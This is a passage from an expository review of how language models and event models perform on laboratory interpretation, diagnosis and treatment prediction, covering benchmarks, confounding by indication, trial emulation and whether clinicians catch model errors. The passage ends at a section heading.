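Claude Opus 5 named the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but completed all the required actions in only 29.4%, which was the best result. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 87.4% and 24.3%. GPT-5.3-codex had the largest gap between the two, at 84.4% and 8.7%.

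The all-or-nothing scoring makes these failures look worse than they are. The typical case requires five actions. A model that completed each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all five in 44% of cases (0.85⁵), almost exactly Claude Opus 5's 44.1% for required actions. A model can also lose a point for not asking about a symptom that the patient has already mentioned. The result is still a reason not to treat diagnostic accuracy as a measure of the whole assessment.

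The omissions could matter a great deal for the 63-year-old woman with the falling haemoglobin. She probably has iron deficiency, and a model could guess this from her haemoglobin and the size of her red cells. If its answer included neither a question about bleeding nor a suggestion to examine her bowel, it would count as correct but could still miss a cancer.

### One hundred cases from a textbook

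Language models score best on tidier material, such as textbook cases. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all 100 cases from a textbook of clinical pathology and laboratory medicine. Each case has a history, examination findings, initial test results and about three open-ended questions. They used the ordinary web versions, as a clinician might.

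Two specialists scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. They gave one to six points each for diagnosis, interpretation of the results, management and safety, for a total of 4 to 24. They also flagged any answer with a recommendation that was clearly unsafe or contrary to guidelines. The researchers also wrote 500 multiple-choice questions about the same cases.

| | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
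|---|---|---|---|
| Average total score (4 to 24) | 22.5 | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Main diagnosis fully correct | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| Answers flagged as unsafe | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| 95% confidence interval for unsafe answers | 0.2–7.0% | 1.1–9.9% | 1.6–11.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions correct | 96% | 95% | 94% |

The confidence intervals for unsafe answers overlap so much that the study can't rank the models on safety. The threshold for flagging an answer as unsafe was also high. Ulutaş and Pekmezci warn that an unflagged answer could still recommend too many tests, put things in the wrong order or send a patient for urgent care too late.

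These are strong results, particularly for open questions, but teaching cases are edited to remove irrelevant information, include what the student needs and make sure there is an answer. They also leave out practical problems such as mislabelled samples and previous results held at another hospital. Nearly every patient in them has something worth diagnosing, so they can't show how often a model would wrongly diagnose disease in a healthy person with one slightly raised liver enzyme.

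The models may also have seen the book in training, as the researchers acknowledge. The cases include tissue samples and blood smears, but the models received only written descriptions from someone who had already examined them under a microscope.

### What the record supports on admission

In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder and messier task. They used 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV that ended in hospital admission, and gave the models only the information recorded by the moment of admission. The models wrote their own lists of diagnoses, which the team compared with the diagnoses recorded for the emergency visit.

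Many of those diagnoses could not yet be made from the available evidence. A language model compared each one with that evidence and classified 32.7% as having direct support, such as a scan or a blood result. It classified another 37.0% as having only indirect support, such as a drug the patient was already taking, and the other 30.4% as having none, often because they depended on later results. Four clinicians rechecked a sample of 1,000 visits, and at least three of them agreed with the model's classification in 76% of cases. The distinction between direct and indirect support is therefore imprecise, but a test that counted every recorded diagnosis would clearly have included some that could not yet be made.

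The main scores count only diagnoses with direct support. The table gives precision and recall, as defined earlier, and F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 77% | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 83% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained further on this hospital's records | 48% | 54% | 0.51 |
| One clinician, on 1,000 visits | 20% | 68% | 0.31 |

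The low precision is partly due to how the records list diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.8 listed 5.8 diagnoses per visit and the clinician listed 2.6, while the records contained about 1.4. Even if Claude Opus 4.8's list had included every recorded diagnosis, its precision could not have exceeded 1.4/5.8, or about 25%. When a doctor suspects a heart attack and rightly rules it out, the record does not include that diagnosis, so this scoring counts the suspicion as a mistake. The specially trained model had the highest F1 largely because it had learned to name only one or two diagnoses, as in the hospital's records.

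EarlyDx is less informative about blood tests than its size suggests. Only 16% of visits had laboratory results from before the cut-off, because admitted patients' results are usually timestamped at or after admission. Chief complaints, vital signs, heart tracings and scan reports supplied much more of the evidence.

Li and colleagues also separated diagnoses stated word for word in the input from those a reader would have to infer. They report that models without special training recovered 37–65% of the stated diagnoses but only 3–31% of the inferred ones, while the clinician did about equally well on both. They conclude that the models mostly extract diagnoses already written in the input. However, these numbers don't fit the table above. Since 43% of the supported diagnoses were stated, a model at the top of both ranges would have an overall recall of 46%, far below the 77% and 83% reported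 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The gap between stated and inferred diagnoses may be real, but its size is uncertain until the team explains this discrepancy.

Performance also fell with age in all four systems compared by age group. For Nemotron-550B, a large open model, F1 was 0.49 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.35 for those over 75. For GLM-5.2, it fell from 0.48 to 0.30. The specially trained model's score fell less, from 0.80 to 0.72. These scores come from a subset of visits, so only the trend is comparable with the main results, and the analysis leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Li and colleagues point out that older patients have more illnesses and more recorded diagnoses per visit. Older patients also use hospitals most, so an average over all ages will overstate how well a model does on many wards.

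The models may also have been trained on the test records. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the first half of a scan report, both occasionally reproduced runs of ten words from the hidden half. They consider this too weak to prove memorisation, since scan reports use many stock phrases. But the tests by Hager, Schwethelm and Li, and the test of MIRA, all draw on the same Boston records, so training on those records could inflate all of their results.

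### Findings that nobody recorded

Language models sometimes state things that are not in the record, which researchers call hallucination. Suppose a 63-year-old woman's haemoglobin is falling and her red cells are getting smaller, but she has never had a test for ferritin, the protein that stores iron. A model might still write that "low ferritin confirms iron deficiency", because those words often appear together. A hurried doctor might then skip the ferritin test.

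Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe an Italian evaluation that first compared three models on 25 laboratory reports. The rate of invented content was 4.3% for GPT-4, 5.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and zero for Claude 3 Opus. The researchers then ran a Claude-based system on 100 reports from three laboratories, and reviewers found no invented content. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 reports a day at a laboratory that issues 1,000. The researchers had also told the system to interpret the results without making a diagnosis, which gave it fewer opportunities to invent content.

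Models still make mistakes on messier material. In a test on 120 real urine reports from patients with kidney disease, five newer models did well overall, but some invented details or misunderstood information specific to the analyser. Invented findings seem to be rarer than before, at least on narrow tasks, but they are still hard to spot because they fit the case so well.

### Units, ranges and spoiled samples

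A vitamin D result of 50 is ample if it is measured in nanograms per millilitre, the usual American unit. If it is measured in nanomoles per litre, as in British laboratories, it equals 20 nanograms per millilitre, which many doctors consider borderline. Both readings are plausible, so a model that assumed the wrong unit could not detect the error from the number alone.

Newer models are probably much better at comparing a test result with its reference range, which Llama 2 Chat did poorly. A model that misread half of all high results would be unlikely to diagnose nearly 90% of the abdominal cases. But scan reports provided much of the evidence for those diagnoses. In 83% of patients with appendicitis, the report explicitly described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or full of fluid. A model could therefore score well while still misreading some of the blood tests.

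This failure is also the easiest to prevent, because ordinary software can compare a number with a range perfectly and pass the answer to the language model. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe systems that look up the relevant range in a controlled set of documents before answering. In one evaluation, this lookup improved the choice of range. The documents have to be current and belong to the laboratory that ran the test.

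A result can also be misleading even when the sample was measured accurately. If a nurse takes blood from an arm with a glucose drip in it, the drip fluid may dilute the sample, making glucose look very high and almost everything else low. Taken at face value, these results would suggest severe diabetes. According to the same review, GPT-4 was worse than trained staff at recognising simulated samples of this kind. GPT-4 is an old model, but teaching cases can't show whether its successors are better, because they use uncontaminated samples.

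### The same question, a different answer

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the same test results can produce "probably iron deficiency" on one attempt and "no action needed" on the next.

Ulutaş and Pekmezci ran each case once, so ChatGPT-5.2's 88% could describe two very different models. One always fails the same 12 cases. The other has a 12% chance of failing any case on any run. For the second, asking three times and taking the majority answer would raise accuracy to

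0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 = 0.96

It would stay at 88% for the first, and all three answers would agree on each mistake. Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning.

A hospital can reduce this variation by fixing the prompt, settings and model version, but it has less control over a commercial service. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad note that suppliers may change a model in ways that alter its response to the same input, and recommend retesting after every substantial update. Patients who use a chatbot at home won't know when the model has changed.

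Hager and colleagues found a related problem, sensitivity to order and wording. The newer accuracy figures don't measure this sensitivity, so it is too early to say that better models have overcome it.

### A false statement in the prompt

Suppose the woman's record lists thalassaemia trait, an inherited condition that makes red cells small, because someone copied it from another patient's chart. A model that relied on this entry would attribute her small red cells to the trait and might not mention iron. A careful doctor would see that the entry can't be right, because people with the trait have small red cells all their lives, whereas hers have been shrinking for five years.

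Mistakes like this do reach records. Schwethelm and colleagues warn that discharge summaries can contain text copied from earlier visits and can omit doubts the doctors had at the time. If models do recover stated diagnoses more readily than unstated ones, as Li and colleagues report, a correct diagnosis in the record will help them, but a false one will do harm.

High benchmark accuracy is weak evidence that a model can detect false statements in a patient's history. The history is true in most benchmark cases, so a model that accepted every statement would score almost as well. A fair test would insert one plausible but false statement into each record and measure how often the model detected the conflict with the test results. A version for patients could put the false statement in a question, such as "My doctor says this is just my age, so I can ignore it?"

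### Explanations written after the answer

A language model may give a convincing explanation that played no part in producing its answer. Such explanations are easy to produce. To train their model, Li and colleagues gave another language model the patient's record and the recorded diagnoses, and asked for reasoning that ended in those diagnoses. They told it to work through the findings first and not to start a sentence with the name of the disease. But the example they print, for a patient with bleeding around the brain, starts by saying that the scan confirmed the bleed, then describes the scan and mentions the heart tracing and blood tests.

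The researchers describe these texts as explanations after the fact. A doctor who didn't know how one was written could easily mistake it for the reasoning that led to the diagnosis. Models in ordinary use don't normally have the answer in advance, but they can also settle on a diagnosis early and then write the most plausible argument for it.

Language models do not reliably give better answers when they write out their reasoning. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3.6's accuracy on the original abdominal cases from 90.4% to 89.3%, and increasing it raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 87.4% to 88.6%, but differences this small could be due to chance.

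An explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. The woman's doctor can look up whether her haemoglobin really fell from 13.8 to 12.3. But the records don't show whether the model suggested iron deficiency because of that fall, so the doctor shouldn't assume that the model would suggest it for the next patient with the same pattern.

### When patients enter their own results

Patients often give a chatbot less information than any of these tests do. If the 63-year-old woman typed "haemoglobin 12.3, is that normal?", the correct answer would be yes, but her question would leave out the worrying fall over five years. A good chatbot would ask for earlier results. Connecting the chatbot to her record would solve this problem but also bring in whatever errors the record contains.

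The effect of conversation on diagnosis depends heavily on the model. Fang and colleagues compared diagnoses made from a complete intake summary with diagnoses made by questioning the simulated patient. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in conversation, while DeepSeek-v4-pro did 34.5 points worse and reached the right diagnosis in only 29.4% of cases. Both models could look competent on a textbook case. The simulated patients were more cooperative than many real ones, who may not know which drug they take or may leave after the first reassuring reply.

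People tend to like language models' explanations of test results. Ulutaş and Pekmezci report that evaluators often preferred ChatGPT's replies to those of medical professionals on laboratory questions from social media. In the Italian evaluation, 90% of 70 patients rated the explanations positively. But patients can judge only whether an explanation is clear and kind, not whether it is right. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad conclude from several such comparisons that chatbots explain results usefully but vary in how complete and clinically appropriate their answers are.

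The most dangerous error is to miss an emergency. A potassium result of 7.0 mmol/L might be caused by a delay in transporting the sample, or it might mean the patient's heart is about to stop, and a chatbot can't tell which. The only safe advice is to get urgent care and repeat the test. If a chatbot instead explained that transport delays can raise the result and suggested repeating the test next week, the patient could die even though every sentence in the answer was accurate.

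EarlyDx gives some idea of how current models balance catching urgent conditions against raising false alarms. For six such conditions, including heart attack, stroke and sepsis, GPT-5.5 listed 75% of the recorded cases and Claude Opus 4.8 listed 85%, while the clinician listed 78%. But only 25–28% of the models' warnings matched a recorded diagnosis, compared with 44% of the clinician's. In a sample of 200 visits, Claude Opus 4.8 raised such a warning in 46, although only 14 had one of the six diagnoses on record.

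Those patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital, and staff had already measured their vital signs. Emergencies are much rarer among people typing in results at home. If 50 of 10,000 users had one, a chatbot with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch about 43, miss seven and send roughly 1,800 others to hospital unnecessarily. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in healthier people, but the chatbot might also miss a larger share of emergencies, because it would have only the information users thought to type.

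## Can a model trained on past records recommend treatment?

A model trained on past records usually can't recommend treatment by itself. Records show what happened to patients who were given a drug, but a doctor needs to know how the drug would change a particular patient's outcome. The two can differ so much that a drug that saves lives appears to kill. One generative model predicted the right direction of effect in 41 comparisons with published results. Another, tested with deliberately wrong treatments, forecast about the same benefit from the wrong drug as from the right one. A recommendation needs support from randomised trials, or from studies that use records but are designed to resemble such trials as closely as possible.

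### How a good drug can look harmful

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients with the same disease, half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to most of the severely ill patients and few of the others.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
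| All | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

A drug can lower mortality among both severely ill and less ill patients even though 25% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated ones. This can happen when most of the treated patients were severely ill to begin with. The problem is called confounding by indication, which means that the reason for giving the treatment also affects the outcome.

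To find out what the drug does, one has to compare the same mix of patients with and without it. If all 200 received it, 30 severe and 5 mild patients would die, or 17.5%. If none did, 50 severe and 10 mild patients would die, or 30%. In symbols, with s for severity,

P(death if everyone is treated) = Σ P(death | treated, s) × P(s)

The misleading 25% is an average of the same death rates, weighted by the severity mix among treated patients (80% severe) instead of among all patients (50% severe).

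Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer. A severe patient had an 80% chance of treatment, so each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 patients. Each treated mild patient counts as 1/0.2, or 5 patients. This gives 24 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 35 weighted deaths out of 200 patients. The estimate is fragile where treatment is rare, because the single death among treated mild patients counts as five.

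If the record includes severity, an event model can take it into account, and could correctly give a severely ill patient a 30% risk of death with the drug and 50% without it. But if only the doctor at the bedside could see how ill the patients were, adding the drug to a patient's record would raise the predicted risk from 18% to 25%. Good calibration would not prevent this, because 25% of treated patients did die.

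The bias can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. Doctors often reserve demanding treatments, such as some chemotherapy, for fitter patients. *lepidoptera* (2026), a paper on software for causal simulation, includes an invented cancer trial in which fitter patients were more likely to receive the active drug. A simple comparison overstated the drug's effect by about 30%.

### The asthma patients who seemed safe

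*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known real case, a 1990s research project that trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network ranked patients by risk most accurately, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

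Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk when deciding whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept them alive.

The project chose logistic regression over the neural network because nobody could tell what else the network had learned in the same way. These models only predicted deaths and did not recommend treatment, but their predictions would have become treatment decisions once a hospital used them to choose who received care. The same could happen with any event model that a hospital uses to set priorities.

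### What the developers claim

The two best-known event models are Delphi-2M and Curiosity. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the links that Delphi-2M finds between diseases as causes that doctors could act on. Waxler and colleagues leave questions such as "What if metformin were initiated today?" to future work on Curiosity. They say this work will need training objectives designed to estimate the effects of decisions.

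*Epic Launches Comet* (Pennic, 2025) lists "treatment outcomes" among the things the model estimates, which may suggest that it can recommend treatment. Waxler and colleagues did test Comet on patients who had just started a diabetes drug, for example by having it predict whether their HbA1c, the marker of average blood sugar, would be below 7% two to four months later. But these patients were taking the drug their doctor chose, so the prediction doesn't show what their HbA1c would have been on another drug.

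Epic is aware of the difference between correlation and causality. The summary of NEJM AI's *Epic's Approach to AI with Seth Hain* (2026), a podcast interview with one of Curiosity's developers, calls it essential to understand both. The difficulty of telling them apart also affects Epic's Best Care Choices, the tool described earlier that shows which treatments worked for similar patients. Those patients are similar only in what their records contain, and their doctors may have chosen different drugs for reasons that aren't in the records.

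*Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) describes a model that simulates how a patient's future would differ if, for example, the patient were older or had worse kidney function. The paper suggests that simulations showing higher mortality at older ages may encourage patients to start treatment sooner. But higher mortality at 75 than at 65 doesn't show that treatment works better at 65. Showing that would require comparing similar patients who started treatment early with those who started late.

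### HealthFormer and 41 published results

*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that a generative model can simulate treatment. It describes HealthFormer, a model trained on a research cohort of about 15,000 people with unusually detailed measurements, including blood tests, sleep recordings and diet logs. To simulate a drug, the software adds tokens representing the drug to a person's history and predicts a later measurement. The estimated effect is the difference between that prediction and one made without the tokens.

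The team compared these estimates with 41 results from published trials and reviews of trials. For each result, they generated 200 artificial patients who matched the reported averages for characteristics such as age and weight. HealthFormer predicted the right direction of effect in all 41 cases, and its estimate fell within the published 95% confidence interval in 30. The table shows some estimates that fell within the interval and some that fell outside it, all for treatments that reduced the measured value.

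| Treatment and measurement | HealthFormer | Published result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | 18.1% | 18.6% (17.5–19.7) |
| Amlodipine, systolic blood pressure | 7.9% | 7.5% (6.5–8.5) |
| Atorvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 25.1% | 37% (35.5–38.5) |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% (43–49) |
| High-dose semaglutide, body weight | 8.3% | 14.9% (13.8–16.0) |
| Ramipril, systolic blood pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% (1.5–3.3) |

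The agreement on direction is weaker evidence than it sounds. Every treatment was already established and every reported change was an improvement, so a rule that every treatment improves every measure would also have scored 41 out of 41. The methods section mentions side effects, such as the slight rise in blood sugar with statins, but the results don't include any. A harder test would add drugs that failed in trials.

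Getting the size right in 30 out of 41 cases is more impressive, and suggests that the model has learned something about how strongly these treatments act. But a doctor usually has to choose between treatments, and the errors matter for that choice. HealthFormer predicted almost the same fall in cholesterol for atorvastatin and rosuvastatin, while the trial found a difference of nine percentage points. In a separate simulation, though, it ranked five cholesterol treatments in an order consistent with their known strength. Lutsker and colleagues attribute the underestimates mainly to the cohort, in which few people had changes as large as those in trials, and to drug tokens that don't separate moderate from intensive statin treatment.

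The comparison is also mismatched, because HealthFormer's estimates are differences from a simulated untreated group, while the paper plots the published results as changes from baseline. In ALLHAT, the source of the amlodipine figure, every participant received an active drug. In LIFE, another source, blood pressure fell almost as much on the rival drug, atenolol, as on losartan, the drug HealthFormer simulated. Randomisation makes the difference between groups trustworthy, but the change within one group can include the effects of other drugs and of the passage of time. Matching the published figures from these trials therefore does not show that HealthFormer reproduces a randomised effect.

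HealthFormer is less likely than models of hospital care to lack data on the main reason a patient was treated. Doctors prescribe statins largely because of a patient's cholesterol, which is one of the model's inputs.

The 41 comparisons also cover only measurements, not illness or death. A drug can improve measurements while making illness or death more likely. In a trial published in 2007, torcetrapib raised HDL ("good") cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, but more people died on it than on the comparison treatment.

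Lutsker and colleagues also used data from 200 participants in a nutrition trial. The correlation between predicted and actual changes over six months averaged 0.64 across six measurements, but the model had received glucose readings, diet logs and clinic results from those same six months. The average correlation was 0.39 when the model had only the information available at the start, which is when someone would have to choose a diet. All 200 had followed the personalised diet, so even a perfect correlation would not show who would have done better on a different diet. The researchers say they don't present HealthFormer as a causal model.

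### What happens when the drug is wrong

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, ran the kind of test that HealthFormer lacks. They trained an event model on intensive-care records from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, then added drug orders to patients' records to see how the simulated futures changed. Some orders were right for the patient's problem, and some should have made it worse. They also tried pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should not affect the values they studied within hours.

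| Order written into the record | Outcome | Expected change in its probability | Forecast change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, for high potassium | Next potassium below 5.5 | Up | +1.8 |
| Potassium chloride, for high potassium | Next potassium below 5.5 | Down | +1.3 |
| Norepinephrine, for low blood pressure | Next blood pressure adequate | Up | −1.4 |
| Insulin, for high potassium | Low blood sugar within six hours | Up | +3.1 |

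Giving potassium to someone who already has too much is dangerous, yet the model forecast almost as much improvement with potassium as with insulin. A plausible explanation is that a doctor who orders potassium after a high result has probably concluded that the result was false, perhaps because red cells burst in the sample. The next result would then be normal, and the model would have learned that such orders precede normal results. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure, but doctors give it to patients whose pressure is low and not recovering, so the model associated it with worse outcomes. In all four situations where the team compared a right treatment with an opposite one, the opposite treatment did not make the forecast worse.

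The model did much better on side effects, and predicted all four that the team had chosen in advance. When doctors order insulin to lower potassium, low blood sugar is almost always unintended, so the reason for the order doesn't distort the link between the two. Pantoprazole barely changed the forecasts, so the model didn't treat every order as a sign of illness. Event models may therefore be more useful for warning about a drug's side effects than for estimating its intended benefit, though four side effects are a small sample.

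A conventional decision-tree model fitted to the same hospital group's records did worse. It predicted that insulin would lower the chance of an acceptable potassium level by 11 percentage points, and that norepinephrine would lower the chance of adequate blood pressure by almost 15. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the errors come at least partly from what the records contain, which a larger model would not correct.

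### Language models and what trials have already shown

A language model can instead base treatment recommendations on the guidelines and trial reports in its training text. If it suggests an SGLT2 inhibitor, the type of diabetes drug described earlier, for the 63-year-old woman with declining kidneys, it may be repeating a conclusion from randomised trials, so the suggestion can be sound even though the model has never estimated an effect from records. This does not establish that doctors who see such suggestions make fewer treatment errors.

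Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested how much models use the identity of a drug when they predict a trial's result. He asked Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, for the difference in outcome between two groups in 878 comparisons, with the drug named and with it hidden. With the drug hidden, the model's squared error was 46% lower than that of always guessing the average. With the drug named, it was 57% lower. Most of the apparent skill therefore came from the disease, the outcome and the trial's design. Naming the drug removed a fifth of the remaining error:

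1 − (1 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.46) = 0.20

Naming the drug reduced the error by 8% for two smaller language models, while a decision-tree model trained on a registry of trial results did worse when given the drug. The test is somewhat harsh, because a description of the patients often reveals the type of drug being tested. On the other hand, the language models' training data may have included some of the results. For Llama 3.1, Koyun could isolate 217 comparisons completed after its training data ended, and naming the drug reduced the error by only 1%, with a confidence interval from −10% to 12%. This estimate is too imprecise to settle whether the model had memorised results, but it doesn't support the idea that the model can predict the effect of an untested treatment.

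### The AI Clinician

Before these models existed, researchers tried to learn the best treatment directly from health records. The best-known attempt was the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis.

They used reinforcement learning, which works out from sequences of actions which ones lead to the best final result. The team divided patients' conditions into 750 states and the possible treatments into 25 combinations of doses, one for every four hours. Survival to 90 days earned 100 points and death cost 100. Leaving aside a small discount for later rewards, the value of a treatment in a given state is

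value = Σ P(next state | state, treatment) × value of next state

The AI Clinician estimated these probabilities from 17,083 intensive-care stays in Boston, then chose the treatment with the highest value in each state. In 79,073 stays at other American hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave.

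That result could appear even if the advice were worthless. For a stable patient, the doctor and the software would both choose no vasopressor, and the patient would probably survive. For a deteriorating patient, the doctor might give far more than the software recommended, and the patient might die anyway. Agreement would then be associated with survival because the doctor and the software agree more often on patients who are easier to treat. Dividing patients into 750 states helps only if the state captures what the doctor saw at every four-hour step.

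A better way to evaluate a treatment policy on old records is to reweight the patients whose doctors happened to follow it, as in the example with 200 patients. Komorowski and colleagues did this too, but the weights multiply at every step. In a simplified case where doctors choose the recommended dose 70% of the time, only 0.7¹⁸, or 0.16%, of patients receive it at all 18 steps of a three-day stay. That leaves about 28 of the 17,083 patients, each counted as more than 600, so a few deaths among them could reverse the result.

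Omer Gottesman and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) that policies trained on sepsis records recommended very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so the records associate aggressive treatment with death. The policies favored minimal treatment because the records contain almost no examples of it, and therefore hardly any evidence against it.

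A later randomised trial, CLOVERS, published in 2023, compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid in 1,563 patients with sepsis. By day 90, 14.0% of the patients given less fluid had died, compared with 14.9% of those given more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial used one strategy for everybody in each group, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from tailoring doses to each patient. But it gives little reason to think that the AI Clinician's general tendency to recommend less fluid would have saved many lives.

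### Predictions that make themselves true

A model that only predicts can also change treatment. Suppose doctors treat two groups of 1,000 patients each, and 60% of the first group and 20% of the second die. A model learns these risks correctly. Doctors then decide treatment is futile for anyone with a risk above 50% and stop giving it to the first group, where it had been preventing 300 deaths. The table shows how the model's AUC changes, and how it would have changed if doctors had instead given the first group an effective extra treatment.

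| | Deaths in higher-risk group | Deaths in lower-risk group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 600 | 200 | 0.71 |
| Treatment withheld from higher-risk group | 900 | 200 | 0.85 |
| Extra treatment for higher-risk group | 200 | 200 | 0.50 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the model when its use was harmful, because the model would look much better, and switch it off when its use saved 400 lives, because it would look worthless.

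In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues proved under what conditions using a model harms a group of patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. Their proof covers a simple setting with one treatment and one yes-or-no feature of the patient.

They also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, it has not helped them make better decisions. Predicted risks match death rates in both periods, so patients with the same predicted risk die at the same rate as before, and using the model has had no overall effect on deaths. A model that helps patients should become miscalibrated, because it will overestimate the risk of those it helps.

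In the harmful case, a calibration check would at first reveal a problem, because the model predicts that 60% of patients will die and 90% do. But a team that saw this as ordinary drift would recalibrate the model to predict 90%. The model would then be accurate and well calibrated, and doctors would have even more reason to withhold treatment. To detect the harm, the hospital would need to record which treatments patients received and compare their survival with that of similar patients whose doctors didn't use the model.

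The danger is greatest for predictions of death, such as those Epic has tested for patients admitted to hospital, using its larger version of Curiosity. A high predicted risk could reasonably start a conversation about what the patient wants, but it isn't evidence that treatment would fail.

### What can support a recommendation

When no trial exists, the best use of records is usually trial emulation. Researchers describe the randomised trial they would ideally run, including who could join, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would start, and then reproduce it as closely as they can with past patients. For the 63-year-old woman, they might select people with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR between 60 and 75 who started either an SGLT2 inhibitor or another diabetes drug. Comparing two drugs reduces confounding by indication, because doctors thought patients in both groups needed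 more treatment. The researchers would adjust for earlier kidney results, urine protein and blood sugar, and use measured eGFR as the outcome rather than a diagnosis code.

Follow-up has to start on the day of the prescription. If the study instead counted anyone who took the drug during a five-year period as treated, everyone in the treated group would have survived at least until their first dose, while anyone who died before taking it would count as untreated. The drug would seem to prevent deaths even if it had no effect.

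Trial emulation still assumes that the records contain the important reasons for choosing each treatment, and that similar patients received different treatments. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance claims to emulate 32 real trials. Shirley Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the correlation between the emulated and actual results was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose designs the data could reproduce closely, and 0.53 for the others.

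An event model can simulate the outcomes in such a study, but it still needs good data. Lyu and colleagues emulated two trials with TWICE. One had found that a muscle relaxant did not reduce deaths in patients with severe lung injury, and the model's prediction matched. The other, RECOVERY, had found that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated patients with Covid-19 by about a third, with a rate ratio of 0.64. The model's ratio was 0.95. No drug order in either emulation changed the predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 percentage points, so the match with the first trial may only mean that the model's predictions hardly change with drug orders. RECOVERY was also a hard test because the model's data did not include Covid-19 test results.

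A randomised trial avoids the problem of hidden reasons by assigning treatment at random. In the example at the start of this section, a coin toss would put about 50 severe and 50 mild patients in each group of 100. About 17.5% of the treated group and 30% of the untreated group would die, even if nobody had recorded severity. Researchers can also randomise whether doctors use a model, to test the software and doctors together.

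Trials mostly report average effects, and this is where an event model could help with treatment. If a drug reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, then

absolute benefit = risk without the drug × relative reduction

Suppose a trial found that a drug lowers the risk of moderate kidney disease by 30%. For a patient with a 31% risk, the benefit would be 9.3 percentage points, so doctors would have to treat about 11 such patients to prevent one case. For a patient with a 3% risk, the benefit would be 0.9 points, and doctors would have to treat about 111 such patients to prevent one case. The drug might be worth its side effects and cost for the first patient but not for the second.

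This calculation needs the risk without the drug, which an event model doesn't give exactly. Its 31% is the risk for similar patients under usual care, some of whom went on to take the drug. If half of them had taken it from the start, the risk without it would be 31% divided by 0.85, or 36%. Developers could correct for this if they knew who had taken the drug and when, but they would first have to say which treatments their predicted risks assume.

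## Do clinicians catch the model's errors?

Clinicians catch some of a model's errors but miss many others, and they also ignore much of its sound advice. In one randomised trial, doctors who could consult a chatbot scored 14 percentage points lower when half of its answers contained deliberate errors, even though all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. At a group of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians made fewer errors when a language model reviewed their decisions, as judged by other doctors who checked the records. A later randomised trial at the same clinics found no clear benefit to patients.

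### What a clinician needs to overrule a model

To catch an error, a clinician needs information that didn't come from the model, time to look at it, the skill to judge it, and the authority to act on a different conclusion.

Errors in a risk score are hard to catch because doctors have little to check the score against. Suppose an event model gives the 63-year-old woman a 1% risk of bowel cancer. Her doctor hasn't followed enough similar patients to know whether 1% or 3% is right. The doctor may know something the record lacks, such as a change in bowel habits that she mentioned today. But the score doesn't show whether the model has already accounted for her falling haemoglobin, so the doctor can't tell whether to raise the estimate for it.

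A written explanation gives the doctor more to check, but it also directs attention to the facts it mentions. If a language model wrote that a patient's haemoglobin was "stable and within the normal range" when it was normal but not stable, the doctor would have to open five years of results to find the error. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (2024) argues that a written rationale helps physicians judge whether an answer is likely to be correct. That works if the mistake appears in the rationale, but not if the model has left out the relevant fact.

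Time is often the scarcest of the four. Clinicians at Memorial Hermann saved an average of nine seconds by starting from an AI draft, and opening one earlier blood result to check the draft could easily take longer than that.

### When the advice is deliberately wrong

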